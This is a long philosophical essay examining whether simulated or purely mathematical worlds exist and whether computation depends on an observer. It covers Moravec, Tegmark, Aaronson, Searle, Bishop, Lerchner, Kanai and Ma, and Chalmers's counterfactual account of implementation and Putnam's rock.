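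Anyone who thinks that running a simulation makes its world real has to say at which step of the argument that world stops being real. The best step to reject is probably the first, which replaces a running program with a stored history. Someone who thinks that computation is a process can say that storing a record of the process is different from carrying it out. Tegmark would answer that relativity already treats our universe as a four-dimensional whole in which the past and future both exist. But physical laws connect earlier events in our universe with later ones, while the parts of a memory stick that store successive moments need not affect one another.

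Tegmark leaves open whether a universe that already exists as a structure might exist "more" if someone also runs it on a computer.

### Wei Dai's objection to "all possible interpretations"

Wei Dai announced the "everything" mailing list in January 1998 to discuss the idea that all possible universes exist. When Moravec presented his argument there in July 1999, Dai accepted the conclusion but not the reasoning. Moravec quotes him in *Interpretations, subjectivity* (1999) as "not a fan of the 'all possible interpretations' approach".

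Dai thought the approach was unnecessary, because a simplicity assumption already implies that all possible objects exist. A collection can be much easier to describe than its members. For instance, a short program can print every string of a million digits, but specifying a typical one of those strings takes about a million digits. Tegmark uses the numbers between 0 and 1 to make the same point. If we should prefer theories that require less information, "everything exists" seems preferable to a theory in which only one complicated universe exists.

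Dai gave two more reasons in *Justifying the Theory of Everything* (2007), a discussion started by a list member called Jason. He argued first that it would be arbitrary for some possible things to exist and others not. His second, practical reason was that unless we are almost certain that the other universes don't exist, we have to take them into account in our predictions and decisions. We might as well then assume that they all exist, and adjust the weights we give them so that every prediction and decision stays the same.

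These reasons are weaker than they look. The hypothesis that *nothing* exists is also very simple, as *why does physics exist* observes. We know it is false only because we have evidence about our own universe, and a theory of everything should account for that evidence too. To do so, it must specify which universe we are in, which may take as much information as we saved by including them all. List members such as Standish (1999), in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*, hoped to reduce the information needed by giving more weight to universes with shorter descriptions. If every prediction stays the same, assuming that all universes exist may be convenient, but the practical argument gives us no evidence that they do.

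Dai also believed there is a fact about what it feels like to be a particular person, even if nobody else knows it. Moravec replied that an engineer who fully understands a robot can explain everything it does without mentioning feelings. An alien with a perfect scan of your body, he said, could do the same for you. It could predict that certain noises would make you fetch a glass of water, and would laugh at anyone who said you *wanted* to help. Moravec concluded that having a subjective life is an attribution, like beauty, except that a mind can attribute it to itself. He added that "existence itself is an attribution".

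The example shows that the alien can predict your behaviour without knowing about your feelings. It does not show that there is nothing further to know, and Dai could say that the alien has missed something.

Moravec had also imagined a gadget with a knob that scanned through mathematical transformations of the sun. Most settings would show noise, but one might reveal a world with intelligent beings. Dai objected that the gadget would have to simulate a new universe, perhaps using the sun as a starting point, and wrote, "I see no reason to call the gadget an interpretation device." In *Re: Interpretations, subjectivity* (1999), Moravec answered that his main example was a Fourier transform, which re-describes a pattern as a sum of waves and requires little computation. He would also expect the inhabitants to describe a long history from before the gadget found them, and to report what had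 happened between visits.

This answer defends the gadget but undermines the original argument, because if the transformation has to be simple, there may be no beings living in the sun. Moravec acknowledges this when he remarks that "We've never looked". If lookup tables are allowed, we don't need to look, because some table is certain to produce any beings we like.

### Whether the table already contains the world

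Suppose the history of a small world is a film of a hundred frames, each made up of a million black or white dots. There are 2 to the power of 100 million possible films, and a clock that ticks a hundred times can be mapped onto any of them. Picking out one film takes a hundred million bits, the same number needed to write it down. The clock supplies only the order of the frames, which page numbers could also supply. Which world we get therefore depends on the table that assigns a frame to each tick, not on the clock.

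So the table already contains the world, much as Copeland's labels for the wall already contained the run of WordStar, and nobody who has the table needs to examine the clock. A chip designer's mapping is different because one short rule about high and low voltages covers every state of the chip. Someone who knows that rule still has to examine the chip to learn the result of a calculation.

Stoica (2013), in *The Tao of It and Bit*, raises a similar problem for Tegmark's CD-ROM, although he finds the idea of a mathematical universe compelling. The meaning of a string of bits depends on the language used to read it. In Tegmark's own code, for example, the number 11220000110 stands for the even-and-odd structure, but a different code could use that number for something else. For any universe, including ours, there is a language in which the string "0" describes it. We would therefore have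 to specify the language too, which requires another language, and so on without end.

Moravec and Tegmark can reasonably reply that they agree with this objection. Moravec himself says that the clock is superfluous and that finding a book in the library takes as much effort as writing it. Tegmark says that the disc makes no difference. Both think the world exists as a mathematical object, which needs no clock to run it or reader to decode it. The objection refutes the claim that a clock simulates our world, but they can drop that claim and still hold that the world exists.

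However, Moravec then loses most of the support that his first four steps seemed to provide. If the clock contributes nothing, the fact that we can match it with a world is no reason to think that the world exists. The only remaining reason is the mathematical realism he introduces at the end, which is not enough by itself. Someone can believe that the number seven exists without believing that any arrangement of numbers feels pain. Computational sufficiency doesn't supply the missing reason, since it applies only to computations that something implements.

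It is especially doubtful that a lookup table could contain a mind, because the table holds only a trace, a list of what happens in which no row produces the next. Tegmark can avoid this problem by choosing a richer structure that includes the laws as well as the history, but he too must assume that a structure can contain experiences without anything to instantiate it. The logician Bruno Marchal has a different argument against the need for a physical machine, based on parts of a computer that stay idle during a run.

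### From any substrate to no substrate

Moravec's argument also depends on a step from the first of these statements to the second:

1. For each physical medium, the simulated world could exist without that medium.
2. The simulated world could exist without any physical medium.

Even if a computation needs no particular medium, it does not follow that it needs no medium at all. A sentence can be in ink, chalk or sound, but a sentence in no medium has never been written or spoken. Moravec's examples of chips, tapes and pulses are all media, so they show only that the choice of medium is free.

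His best reply is to ask what the medium contributes. We can change its material, its speed and the way it represents numbers without the simulated people noticing. If every particular feature of a medium is irrelevant to them, it is hard to see why having a medium at all would matter so much. The ink in the sentence lets people read the words, but simulated people don't need anyone to read them. And if all that matters is an ordered series of distinct states, the natural numbers already provide one.

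The claim that simulated people would notice no difference if no computer ran the simulation assumes that they would still exist. When we move a simulation from one computer to another, there are people in it before and after, so we can sensibly say that their experiences stay the same. But the two sides disagree about whether anyone is left when we take away the last computer. Tegmark's definition of physical existence has the same weakness. In his 1990s paper, a structure with observers in it exists physically if they perceive themselves as living in a physically real world. His opponents can accept that definition and still deny that anyone perceives anything in a structure with no physical instance.

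Tegmark replies that his opponents have not explained what they mean by "physical". He calls physical existence "painfully poorly defined", and doubts whether most physicists would apply the term to galaxies too far away for us ever to see. If "physical" means only that something belongs to the same world as we do, the inhabitants of every structure can call their own surroundings physical. To maintain that computation needs hardware, an opponent needs to name something that chips, tapes and brains all have and the series of numbers lacks.

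## The view that physical reality must come first

Tegmark's challenge was to name something that chips, tapes and brains have and the series of numbers lacks. Some writers try to meet it by arguing that a pattern is different from a thing that has the pattern, and that only things can do anything. Others argue that computation is a description that conscious beings apply to the physical world, so it can't be what produces conscious beings. Both groups conclude that physical reality comes first, but someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

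### Something has to be there to map

Implementation relates a computation to a physical system, so without a system there is nothing to map. The second clause of the simple mapping account says only what must happen next if the system is in a certain state, so if there is no system, every computation satisfies it trivially. Moravec discards the clock and keeps the interpretation, but with nothing left to interpret, the interpretation fits every world equally well.

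This argument shows only that there must already be something to map, not that it must be physical. A mathematical realist will say that numbers qualify because they are distinct and ordered. An opponent then needs a reason to exclude abstract objects, and the usual one is that a description is not the thing it describes.

Suppose a botanist describes an apple on paper, starting with its colour and weight and continuing until the pages specify every atom. The stack of paper never becomes an apple. Realists answer that we should look for the apple in a simulation instead. If a computer uses the description to simulate the apple and somebody eating it, they argue, the apple exists for the eater. We can't take it out of the computer and eat it ourselves, but in their view that shows only that we are outside the simulation.

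The same disagreement arises over causal powers. *The Abstraction Fallacy* gives the example of a graphics chip that simulates photosynthesis without making any glucose. But a simulated leaf does feed a simulated caterpillar, so the powers it lacks are powers over things outside the simulation. The objection is stronger against a description that nobody runs. In a running computer, the state that represents the caterpillar's meal at least helps to cause the state that represents its growth, whereas in a written description, the sentence about the meal does not cause the sentence about the growth.

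### Having a structure and being one

In *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson agrees with Tegmark that the physical world is isomorphic to a mathematical structure, but rejects the further claim that the world *is* that structure. He finds the isomorphism unremarkable because if we can describe something at all, we can describe it mathematically, even if only with an enormous string of bits that lists everything that ever happens.

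Tegmark replied in the comments below the review. He asked for an example of a world that is isomorphic to a mathematical structure without being one, and asked what extra properties it would have. He suggested that, by the definition of isomorphism, nobody could observe them.

Aaronson answered that the additional property is physical existence. He admits that this sounds mysterious if existence is a property like being three-dimensional, which some structures have and others lack. But he thinks we needn't treat it that way. Someone who stubs a toe on a brown rock doesn't complain about a "brown existing rock", since stubbing a toe on it already implies that it exists. In logical notation, the complaint is

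∃!x : Rock(x) ∧ Brown(x) ∧ StubbedMyToe(Me, x)

In words, there is exactly one thing x such that x is a rock, x is brown, and I stubbed my toe on x. The opening symbol expresses existence, which is not one of the listed properties. Let a positive integer y encode everything true of the rock. The integer is isomorphic to the rock under that code, but StubbedMyToe(Me, y) is still false, because I did not stub my toe on an integer.

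The example compares a rock inside the world with a number outside it, whereas Tegmark's claim is about the whole world. If we also encode Aaronson, as an item m, the structure contains a relation between m and y that corresponds to stubbing one's toe. Aaronson's formula is false because it relates the real Aaronson to the encoded rock. The two sides disagree about whether m feels any pain.

Aaronson's argument against the motive for the hypothesis is stronger. Tegmark finds it puzzling that some mathematical structures should be physical and others not. Aaronson thinks the puzzle arises because we start with a list of all structures and ask which ones have the special ingredient that makes them physical. If we start with a world and look for mathematics to describe it, we will inevitably leave an infinite amount of mathematics unused, and that needs no explanation. He compares the puzzle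 to being amazed that only one person is you. He also thinks that saying "everything exists" only replaces the puzzle with others, since we would then have to ask why every set of equations gets a universe and why we find ourselves in this one.

Tegmark's supporters sometimes draw the opposite conclusion from the same claim that existence is not a property. They argue that a complete description of a real apple would then be identical to a complete description of an imaginary one, so existence adds nothing. But this follows only if everything an apple has must appear in its description. Aaronson argues that a description can be complete and still leave open whether anything fits it.

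### Chairs, triangles and electric fields

Hut, Alford and Tegmark (2006), in *On Math, Matter and Mind*, debate the hypothesis as three physicists who disagree about it. Mark Alford breaks Tegmark's position into four claims:

1. Physics is converging on a set of ultimate laws.
2. Mathematics is converging on an ultimate form.
3. Physicists will express the ultimate laws in that mathematics.
4. The universe consists of that mathematics.

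Alford doubts the first three partly on historical grounds. Quantum mechanics introduced randomness that earlier physicists would have found unbelievable, and discoveries such as the irrationality of √2 changed people's idea of what mathematics is. Tegmark replies that his hypothesis is not about human progress. Nobody has used most of the integers in a calculation, yet they are well defined. He needs to assume only that the physical world is a mathematical structure and that all such structures exist in the same sense. This reply seems fair, because the world could be a structure that nobody ever discovers.

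Alford's objection to the fourth claim is harder to answer. He thinks the claim only gives us new words for what we already knew, as if someone replaced "it is dark in here" with "I have few visual sensations". He also describes how physicists argue that something is real. For example, we can tell that there is an electric field around a proton because it pushes other positive charges away. Nobody could point to a similar effect of the complex plane. This comes close to defining "physical", since it suggests that physical things affect other things at particular places and times. But the test works only inside a world. The universe as a whole has nothing outside it to push, and on Tegmark's view the field, the charge and the push are all parts of one structure.

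Tegmark argues that anyone who denies the fourth claim must say that the universe has properties its mathematical structure leaves out. Either a larger structure includes those properties, he argues, in which case the universe is that larger structure, or they are not mathematical and have no observable effects. Aaronson avoids both options because he doesn't think existence is a further property that a structure could include.

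Alford also accuses Tegmark of combining two incompatible philosophies. Platonists believe that mathematical truths are about objects that exist independently of us. Formalists believe that mathematics is whatever we can derive from axioms by rules. Gödel's theorem separates the two, because no consistent list of axioms that a computer could generate proves every truth of arithmetic. Tegmark answers that perhaps only "Gödel-complete" structures, about which every question is decidable, exist physically. That may be consistent, but it requires him to explain why only some structures are physical, which he had avoided by saying that *all* of them are.

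Piet Hut suspects that treating the physical universe as a mathematical structure is a category mistake. He argues that a particular chair exists and is different from "chair in general", whereas triangles are always triangles in general. We may discover facts about triangles, but nobody has come across an individual triangle the way one comes across a chair. Tegmark replies that the entire universe is a single mathematical structure, which includes all the particular objects.

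That answers Hut's question about the chair, which can be one particular part of the structure, distinguished from other chairs by its relations to everything else. But Hut could ask the same question about the universe. Just as many things can be triangular, it seems that two universes could have exactly the same structure. Tegmark has to say that they would be one universe. Anyone who thinks there could be two has a reason to believe that a universe *has* a structure and is not identical to it. Tegmark's dilemma doesn't undermine this reason, because neither universe needs a property that the other lacks. The strength of this reason depends on how far we trust our ability to imagine two universes that nothing distinguishes.

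### One description for two oscillators

The physicist Gil Jannes (2009), in *Some comments on "The Mathematical Universe"*, finds a tension between Tegmark's starting point and his conclusion. Tegmark begins by assuming an external reality that doesn't depend on us. Jannes thinks the uncontroversial version of this assumption concerns observable reality, which we can act on and which acts on us. But Tegmark then discards everything observable as "baggage". Jannes reports Tegmark's answer that observable properties emerge again from mathematical analysis of the structure, especially its symmetries.

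Jannes doubts that analysis can always recover them, and gives an example from mechanics. A weight on an ideal spring is a harmonic oscillator, because the spring pulls it back with a force proportional to its displacement. With a different law of force, it is anharmonic. We normally describe either one by its position and momentum, but we can switch to new variables P and Q, chosen so that the energy H and the motion take the form

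H = P, Q = t + Q₀

Here P stays constant, and Q increases steadily with the time t from its starting value Q₀. Every system with one position variable can be written in this form if its motion is bounded and its laws don't change over time. Jannes concludes that the mathematics does not fully describe the physics, because a single mathematical description covers two different physical objects.

The example is weaker than it looks, because a change of variables doesn't alter how long a swing takes. In a harmonic oscillator, large and small swings take the same time, while in most anharmonic ones the time depends on the energy. In the new variables, this difference appears in how far Q increases before the weight is back where it started, and a complete description would include that. Jannes could avoid this objection by choosing one of the unusual anharmonic oscillators whose swings all take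 equally long, but Tegmark could still reply that an oscillator by itself is not a universe. If the weight has neighbours, its distances from them are part of the structure, and they distinguish the two cases. Jannes also notes that the trick generally fails for oscillators that move in two or more dimensions.

Jannes also argues that we needn't speculate about whether aliens would share our mathematics, because we already know many intelligent animals. Chimpanzees can learn to add with written digits, and one parrot seems to have grasped something like zero, but no animal does advanced mathematics. Jannes takes this as evidence that mathematics is partly a human construction. The evidence is weak, because no animal does geology either, yet rocks exist independently of us. He concedes that none of his arguments is conclusive.

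If anything about the world can't be described mathematically, it is most likely how experiences feel. Aaronson mentions the redness of red, and says that some people can always maintain that it is indescribable, others can always deny it, and science can't decide between them. Tegmark thinks mathematics can describe everything. In his debate with Hut and Alford, he describes consciousness as "the way information feels when being processed". Critics who argue from the nature of minds reject this because they think no physical system processes information until somebody interprets it.

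### Whether a voltage is already a symbol

In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, Searle imagined himself following an English rulebook to answer questions in Chinese. His answers could pass for a native speaker's, although he wouldn't understand a word. He concluded that syntax (handling symbols by their form) is not enough for semantics (their meaning). Here he assumed that there were symbols and asked whether anyone understood them. He later claimed that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, so 0s and 1s exist only relative to an interpreter. This claim goes further because it implies that physics alone contains no symbols.

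*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) illustrates this with an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts. In the table, T stands for TRUE and F for FALSE.

| Inputs | Output | If 5 V means TRUE | If 0 V means TRUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | F, F gives F | T, T gives T |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | F, T gives F | T, F gives T |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | T, F gives F | F, T gives T |
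| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | T, T gives T | F, F gives F |

On the first reading, the gate computes AND, which is true only when both inputs are true. On the second, it computes OR, which is true when at least one input is true. We can't determine which reading is correct by measuring the gate. Bishop and Nasuto infer that what a physical system computes always depends partly on an observer's mapping, though they admit that complicated circuits allow fewer consistent readings than simple ones.

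### Bishop's pixies

Mark Bishop had earlier used the same idea in *Dancing with pixies*, an argument that tries to reduce the computational theory of consciousness to absurdity. He begins with a machine that Turing described. A wheel turns by a third of a revolution every second unless someone applies a brake, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. The wheel's next position depends on the brake, so the machine's state table branches. If we know that the brake stays off, the branches disappear, and a wheel that starts in position 1 goes through positions 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1.

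The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a robot has experiences, from when we switch it on until we switch it off, purely because its computer runs a certain program on the inputs from its sensors.
2. Once we know which inputs arrived, the program has only one unbranching series of states to go through, like the wheel with its brake off.
3. The hardware makes no difference. Any machine that goes through the same series has the same experiences, even one built from toilet rolls and coloured stones.
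4. Take a counter that shows 1, 2, 3 and so on without repeating itself. Assign each number to the state that the robot's program was in at the corresponding moment. The counter now goes through the robot's series of states.
5. The counter therefore has the robot's experiences. So does anything else that never repeats a state, which by Putnam's principle includes every ordinary open system.
6. Experiences of every kind are then everywhere, like little pixies dancing in every rock. If we can't believe this, we must reject the supposition in step 1.

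Bishop's claim is weaker than Putnam's, because he says only that a rock can match one run of a program, not the whole table. He therefore relies heavily on step 3, which assumes that going through the right series of states is enough for experience.

Bishop considers Douglas Hofstadter's objection that such a mapping isn't science because we can draw it up only after the program has run. He replies that the link between 5 volts and TRUE is also a mapping that somebody must supply. He adds that if we run the robot again with the same inputs, we will know the labels in advance. Both points are true, but the counter's labels cover only the recorded run, while a chip designer's short rule about voltages also applies to new runs.

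Another objection, which came from a discussion with Peter Fletcher, is that a machine recognises a particular word only if it would have reacted differently to other words, so a counter that merely copies one run recognises nothing. Bishop accepts that this may be true of recognition but denies that it is true of experience. He supports this denial with a separate argument in which he deletes a robot's unused instructions one at a time. If that argument fails, a computational functionalist can reject step 3 and keep step 1.

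### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind starts from the standard definition of implementation, in which a mapping assigns physical states to abstract ones. He asks what the abstract states and the mapping are and where they exist. His argument doesn't depend on anyone finding a conclusion absurd.

1. At the scale of chips and cells, the physical world varies continuously. Some devices settle into stable conditions, as a transistor does at 5 volts. Lerchner calls this "discretization" and accepts that it is purely physical.
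2. A stable voltage is not yet a symbol. Somebody has to assign the stable conditions to a finite alphabet, such as 0 and 1, and treat many slightly different conditions as the same letter. He calls this "alphabetization".
3. The abstract states are concepts, and a concept such as "red" is what a creature extracts from many experiences of red. Concepts therefore exist only in creatures that have experiences.
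4. The mapping connects physical states with concepts, so it too exists only in the mind of such a creature, which Lerchner calls a mapmaker.
5. Computational functionalists believe that physics produces computation and computation produces consciousness. The true order is physics, consciousness, concepts, computation.

If this is right, making a program more complex can never make it conscious, because every program requires a mapmaker who is already conscious. Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because something hurts, and that it would do the same if the symbol meant nothing.

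Lerchner doesn't restrict consciousness to living things. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, says it is absurd to think a conscious machine is impossible, since there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner could agree, since he allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical constitution. He denies only that its program could make it conscious.

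Lerchner's argument would refute Moravec's position. Without a mapmaker, a running simulation is only a pattern of voltages, and an abstract world that nobody runs lacks even the voltages. The argument is less of a problem for Tegmark. In a footnote, Lerchner considers whether the universe consists of information at the quantum level, and says that somebody would still have to turn quantum states into the classical symbols that computers use. That is compatible with the whole physical world, including mapmakers, being a mathematical structure.

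The argument depends mostly on its third step, which computational functionalists have no reason to accept. An automaton's states are only places in a table, and functionalists who call pain a computational state don't mean that anything in the brain stands for somebody's concept of pain. If we define abstract states as concepts in a conscious mind, computation requires a conscious mind, but only because of that definition.

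### The case for metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto compare Lerchner's argument with Bishop's pixies argument and a long line of older work, including Searle's. They see Lerchner's and Bishop's arguments as complementary. Bishop's shows that if the right computation is enough for consciousness and almost any object can run it, then almost any object would have experiences. Lerchner avoids this conclusion by treating every computation as an observer's description, which gives us no reason to credit a rock or a counter with experiences.

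Bishop and Nasuto also answer an objection to Lerchner from mechanistic accounts of computation, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini and others have developed. On these accounts, a device computes because of how its parts are organised, whatever anyone thinks the parts represent. Bishop and Nasuto reply that if two physically different devices perform the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type to which both belong. Describing the mechanism narrows the type, but somebody still has to decide which devices fall under it. Evolution doesn't settle this either, because natural selection favours mechanisms that help an organism survive, and the same mechanism can support several computational descriptions.

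The point about types is weak. Someone has to choose a definition before we can say that two devices belong together, but the devices may already have something in common. Mammals are also a type that physically different animals share, and zoologists had to decide how to define it, but whales suckled their young long before zoologists existed. The point about evolution is better because it concerns which of several definitions to use for a brain.

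Bishop and Nasuto propose that consciousness depends on metabolism rather than computation. Through metabolism, an organism continually produces and repairs its own parts, and so has something at stake in what happens to it. Nasuto and others built a robot controlled by a network of living rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but the robot showed no evidence of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that it lacked the metabolic organisation of a whole animal. It also lacked almost everything else that a rat's brain has, including its size and wiring, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered.

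### Names, boundaries and grain

The main reply to Lerchner concedes a good deal. Ma and Kanai accept that labels are entirely up to the observer, and that any theory of consciousness that depends on labels fails. But they think that Lerchner and Searle run together three different choices:

- We choose names for the states, such as "1" or "TRUE" for 5 volts.
- We choose what to study: where the system ends, which of its variables to measure, and which disturbances to test it with.
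- We choose a grain, which is the level of detail at which two conditions count as different states.

Names can differ without any of them being wrong about the system, but someone who studies the wrong variables will predict effects that don't occur when they disturb it. Ma and Kanai argue that once we have chosen what to study and a criterion, the system's responses determine the right grain, and different observers should agree on it.

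Ma and Kanai propose two conditions that any computation must meet to be relevant to consciousness. First, it must stay the same when we rename the system's states, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the axes of the graph. Second, it must belong to an organisation in which several variables constrain one another, and this must show in how the system reacts to interference. A recording of a brain's activity fails because it doesn't react as the brain would if we disturb it halfway through. A strip of two metals that bends when heated meets the first condition but not the second, because it has only one variable. Meeting both conditions is not enough for consciousness, and Ma and Kanai leave the question of what else is necessary to other theories.

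Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, give a mathematical version of how a system can group its own states. Let b_x(w) be the output that a system gives if it starts in condition x and then receives the series of inputs w. Two conditions x and y count as the same state when

b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every possible series of inputs w

For example, suppose Turing's wheel has six stopping places instead of three, and the lamp lights at two opposite places. Any two opposite places will then always behave alike, however we use the brake, so the six places form three states without anyone having to name or interpret them. Grouping neighbouring places instead would be wrong, because the wheel would sometimes stay in the same group at the next click and sometimes leave it.

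Kanai and Ma note that this definition considers only a system's outward behaviour, so it treats a lookup table and a brain as equivalent if they would always respond alike. They therefore extend the definition to include disturbances and measurements inside the system.

They use the extended version against the objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. Calling something a simulation means that an observer takes its states to represent another system, which leaves open whether it also has that system's causal organisation. Critics therefore need to identify the organisation that the simulation lacks. Supporters of integrated information theory, for example, which ties consciousness to a physical system's power to affect itself, argue that an ordinary computer can reproduce another system's behaviour perfectly without having the same causal structure.

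### From relative labels to relative computation

The logic gate example shows that the observer chooses only the names for a pattern that the gate determines. Whether we read the gate as AND or OR, one of the two values comes out in exactly one of the four cases, when both inputs have that value. Swapping TRUE and FALSE throughout the table for AND gives the table for OR. The two readings are therefore the same pattern under different names, much as "even and odd make odd" is the same pattern as 0 + 1 = 1. No choice of names can make the gate compute "exclusive or", which is true when the inputs differ, because that function gives each value in two of the four cases.

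In a more ambitious example, Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages, and says that we could read the series as a melody, the same melody backwards, stock prices or noise. His figure uses Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which opens with three identical notes and then a lower one. If the device uses one voltage for each note, its first three voltages are the same and the fourth is different. No key that assigns a note to each voltage can turn this into the backward version, in which the different note comes first. The backward reading is possible only if the device uses different voltages for the same note. If it never repeats a voltage, every melody of the right length will fit, but only with a key that somebody wrote to match the trace, as with Putnam's rock.

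So the fact that labels depend on an observer doesn't show that computation does. Lerchner also needs the premise that grouping physical conditions is as arbitrary as naming them, and his own account of discretization counts against it. A transistor that responds the same way to 4.9 volts and 5.1 volts does so whether or not a mapmaker is present. This reply doesn't help Moravec, however, because a clock that we read through a lookup table has no organisation that disturbing it could reveal.

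Bishop and Nasuto have a stronger argument when they say that somebody must choose the system's boundaries and variables. Ma and Kanai agree, and claim only that experiments can expose bad choices. But two good choices can give different answers. If we add a second lamp that lights at just one of the wheel's six stopping places, opposite places no longer behave alike, and the wheel has six states instead of three. Both answers are objective in the same way as speeds, which depend on a frame of reference but not on anyone's opinion. A chip's designer has decided which pins carry the outputs, but nobody has decided what counts as a brain's outputs. A functionalist who thinks there is a single fact about whether a brain is conscious can't let that fact depend on what we choose to measure.

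## The view that running a computation is an objective causal fact

If Chalmers is right, whether a brain runs a program is an ordinary causal fact, like whether a key opens a lock. Putnam's rock threatens this view because it seems to contain every causal pattern that a program could require. In his 1996 paper, Chalmers argues that it doesn't, but he also finds counterexamples to his first two repairs to his account, and the final version is much stricter than the original.

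### What the rock would have done

Some critics say that Putnam's states are unnatural because each one groups conditions that have nothing in common. Chalmers doesn't use this objection. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line between natural and unnatural states would have to be objective too, and he sees no suitable line. His own two objections concern what the rock would have done in other circumstances.

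His first complaint is that the rock's changes were not reliable, since being in *a* did not ensure that *b* came next. The outside influences that stop the rock from repeating itself could also have disrupted this sequence. If a bird had landed on it at 12:01, the rock might have gone into a condition that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*.

The second complaint is that Putnam's mapping leaves out the table's unused rows. We could assign their states to conditions the rock was never in, but we would have no reason to think those conditions would follow one another as the table requires.

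Both complaints depend on what "if" means in the definition of implementation. The simple mapping account requires only that the rock went into *b* whenever it was actually in *a*. Chalmers requires what he calls a strong conditional, meaning that if the rock *were* in *a*, however it got there, it would go into *b*.

His strengthened definition says that a physical system implements an automaton without inputs, during a given period, if some mapping *f* meets two conditions:

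1. For every state in the table, there is at least one physical state that *f* assigns to it.
2. For every row P → Q in the table, if the system were in a physical state that *f* assigns to P, this would cause it to go into a physical state that *f* assigns to Q.

The second condition is Chalmers's version of the counterfactual condition. Putnam had considered a different version, that if the rock had *not* been in *a*, it would not have gone into *b*. He objected that such claims depend on which possible worlds are most similar to ours, and that this similarity is even vaguer than implementation. Chalmers's condition doesn't involve similarity, because it covers all situations in which the system is in *a*, or perhaps most of them, however different they are from the actual one. Chalmers compares it to a law of nature. If two bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today,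 because of unusual conditions, that would not be a law of gravity.

The words "or perhaps most" reintroduce a little vagueness. Any laptop will fail to run its program reliably if it is hit hard enough, so the definition has to exclude some circumstances. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, thinks what counts as reliable probably varies with context. This variation hardly matters for a laptop and a rock, which differ greatly in reliability, but it could matter for something in between.

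### A clock and a dial

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers says that the requirement of reliable changes is enough on its own to answer Searle's wall example. He adds in a note that Putnam's proof for automata without inputs could be repaired. His 1996 paper makes the repair and shows that even the strengthened definition is much too easy to satisfy.

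The patch uses a clock and a dial. A clock is a part of a system that reliably goes through a series of different states, whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that can be in any of a large number of states and stays in whichever one we put it in. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain both. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial, for example. Sprevak points out that putting a wristwatch inside the system would supply whatever is missing.

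Chalmers claims that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. One such automaton has three states, where P leads to Q, Q leads to P, and R leads to P. If it starts in P, it alternates between P and Q and never reaches R. The notation [*i*, *j*] stands for the system's condition when the clock is in state *i* and the dial is at position *j*.

1. Suppose the dial is actually at position 1. Map [1, 1] to P. The table requires Q next, so map [2, 1] to Q, then [3, 1] to P, and so on.
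2. R has not come up, so use a dial position that the system could have been in but wasn't. Map [1, 2] to R. The table requires P next, so map [2, 2] to P, then [3, 2] to Q, and so on.
3. If any state were still missing, we would start again with dial position 3. Here, every state already has a place.

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 | Clock 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dial 1** | P | Q | P | Q | P |
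| **Dial 2** | R | P | Q | P | Q |

With each tick, the system moves one cell to the right. Every P in the grid has a Q to its right, and every Q and the only R have a P to their right. All three rows of the machine's table therefore hold, including the row for R, which the system never uses. They also hold however the system gets into a cell. If someone had turned the dial to 2 while the clock was in state 3, the system would have been in a Q state, and the next tick would have taken it to P.

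The last column of the grid poses a minor problem because no column follows it. Chalmers solves this by supposing that the clock has infinitely many states, which he thinks is not especially unrealistic for systems that vary continuously.

With a wristwatch added, the rock thus meets the counterfactual condition. Chalmers accepts this but argues that an automaton without inputs has hardly any structure. From each starting state it follows a single path that ends in a loop, and paths can at most join, as the path from R joins the loop of P and Q. Even a wind-up toy has that much structure. Chalmers says that a videotape of his life could go through the same series of states as he does without thinking, because thinking requires at least the possibility of working in more than one way. A functionalist can therefore accept that rocks implement all these automata but deny that any of the automata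 is a mind.

People who are blind, deaf and paralysed may seem to be a counterexample, since they have minds but apparently no inputs or outputs. Chalmers answers that we should move the system's boundary inward. Stimulating such a person's visual cortex would change their internal state in interesting ways, even if nothing is stimulating it now. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has questioned whether such unrealised possibilities could affect anyone's conscious experience.

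### A notebook for the inputs

The clock and dial don't work for machines that take inputs. Suppose we map clock state 1 to "even" for the machine that checks whether it has read an odd or an even number of 1s. The machine should switch to "odd" if the next input is 1 and stay in "even" if it is 0. But the clock goes into state 2 whatever the input is, so clock state 2 would need both labels.

Chalmers gets around this too by adding an input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible series of inputs. A notebook that lists the inputs so far would work. We can then label each possible page of the notebook.

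| Inputs so far | Label |
|---|---|
| none | even |
| 0 | even |
| 1 | odd |
| 0, 0 | even |
| 0, 1 | odd |
| 1, 0 | odd |
| 1, 1 | even |

If we extend the table indefinitely, adding a 1 always takes us to a page with the other label, and adding a 0 to a page with the same label. The notebook therefore satisfies the machine's whole table, and would have done so whatever inputs had arrived. Yet the notebook only recorded the inputs, and whoever wrote the labels did the counting.

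The notebook can't produce outputs, so the result covers only systems that already give the right output for every series of inputs. Any such system with an input memory and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. The dial accounts for states that the automaton can't reach from its starting state.

This revives the case of the prime-testing machine that always prints 0. Putnam's method matched it with a simple machine that prints 0 without testing anything, but only with labels that fitted the number received. If we give the simple machine a notebook, we can label each page in advance. The page that reads "9, then one blank step" gets the label "trying 2", and the next page gets "trying 3". These labels fit every number, so the simple machine counts as a prime-tester under the strengthened definition. Chalmers calls this "quite counterintuitive"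 but thinks that, for automata of this kind, "we are stuck with it."

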